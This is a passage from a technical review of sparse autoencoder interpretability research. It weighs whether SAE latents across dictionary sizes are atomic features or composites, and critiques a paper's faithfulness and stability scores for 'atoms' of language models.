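Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They disagree with Peng and colleagues partly because the two groups compared dictionaries in opposite directions. In their stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues looked for latents of a larger SAE that were missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues looked for latents of a smaller SAE that survive in larger ones. A larger dictionary can keep most of the smaller one's latents and still add many new ones, so both findings can be true. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that small SAEs will be incomplete.

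Leask and colleagues disagree with Peng and colleagues about whether the latents of large SAEs are atomic. Leask and colleagues describe them as sums of latents from smaller SAEs, while Peng and colleagues hold that small SAEs contain the composites and large ones separate those composites into atoms.

Differences in the experiments could explain this. Leask and colleagues studied single-token activations about two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 Small, used SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, and counted a match whenever any latent was close enough. Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts, used TopK SAEs, and required one-to-one matches. Sparsity may be the most important difference. The largest GPT-2 dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but L0 rises only from 35 to 44. If layer 8 of GPT-2 typically has more than 44 features active, the atomic theory predicts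 composites in those large dictionaries.

To test that explanation, one could retrain the larger GPT-2 dictionaries with an L0 of 100 or 200 and train a meta-SAE on each. If the atomic theory is right, the share that the meta-SAE explains should fall towards its chance baseline as the dictionaries grow. If the share stays large, Leask and colleagues' conclusion would hold even at a high L0. It would also help to train a meta-SAE on the 131,072-latent Gemini dictionary, which may be less composite than the smaller ones. Among the latents chosen to detect word beginnings with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, though $k$ also doubled between the two sizes.

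No trained SAE in either study is canonical. Even if every persistent latent were a true atom, about half of the 32,768 latents in the Gemini dictionary would not be.

### A composite can persist too

Persistence is weaker evidence of atomicity than it may seem, because a composite can match one of its parts at a cosine threshold of 0.7. The "ab-" latent that includes some of "a" has a cosine of about 0.85 with the pure "ab-" latent in the largest SAE, so the two would match even at 0.8, the strictest threshold that Peng and colleagues tried. If the parts are orthogonal, up to half of a latent's squared length could come from absorbed features without affecting the count at 0.7. A threshold of 0.95 would be more informative.

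A composite can also persist unchanged. If two atoms almost never occur apart, $\rho$ is close to zero and the recovery principle gives no guarantee for them, so their sum may be the best direction at every SAE size. "Einstein" and "famous scientist" could be such a pair. All the SAEs in a comparison also share the same kind of sparsity constraint, so if $k$ is too low in all of them, they can all learn the same common combinations.

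Agreement between models has the same limitation. Peng and colleagues found that about 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini SAE, or about 8% of its dictionary, each had a Nemotron counterpart whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. These latents are unlikely to be accidents of one model, but both models learned from human text, in which the same things tend to occur together.

A persistent latent may stand for a local code. If a model has a dedicated direction for "the" in mathematical prose, every large enough SAE should find it, whether or not the direction is close to a sum of "the" and "mathematics". A persistent direction probably reflects something stable in the data or the model. To test whether persistence also indicates atomicity, one could decompose persistent and non-persistent latents of similar frequency, using the same candidates and the same $k$. It would be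 good evidence for the atomic theory if the persistent latents decomposed no better than matched random vectors while the others decomposed clearly better.

### Atoms defined by reconstruction and separation

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines atoms as a set of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another and can reproduce the activations using only a few directions for each. The definition does not require atoms to persist. They argue that angles can change without changing the model's output, because one can apply an invertible linear map to the final activations and adjust the output weights to compensate. They therefore measure angles after a transformation that evens out the variance of the activations. For the same reason, the explained share of a decomposition also depends on the choice of map.

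They use two scores. Faithfulness is the explained variance of the activations. Stability is roughly the share of the dictionary for which the largest cosine $\mu$ and the number of active directions $K$ satisfy Donoho and Elad's uniqueness condition, $\mu<1/(2K-1)$. Averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the candidates score as follows:

| Units | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
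| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of standard SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Hu and colleagues' atoms | 99.9% | 99.8% |

These scores don't distinguish atoms from composites. With $K=1$, the stability condition only requires $\mu<1$, which holds whenever no two directions coincide. The nine coloured shapes meet the condition with one active direction per example, and the six separate parts also meet it with two active directions per example.

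The smallest model's SAE may have enough latents to memorise its data. The atoms come from activations on about 20,000 named entities. If "4×" means four times the 9,216 latents used as the unit in the scaling experiment, this SAE has almost 37,000 latents, more than one per entity. A table with one direction for every entity would score almost perfectly on both measures. Hu and colleagues also found that reconstruction becomes reliable only when the SAE is large enough for the amount of data. They take this to mean that more data contain more atoms, but memorisation would produce the same pattern.

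Hu and colleagues' theorem on identifying atoms shows that an SAE whose weights are set to the given atoms reconstructs every activation exactly, provided that the strengths are large enough relative to the interference. An SAE can therefore represent the atoms, but the theorem doesn't prove that training finds them or that no other dictionary would do as well. Hu and colleagues do report that encoders and decoders trained from random weights converge to the structure the theorem describes. Measuring reconstruction on entities left out of training would be a better check, because parts that many entities share should also help reconstruct new ones, while a direction memorised for one entity should not.
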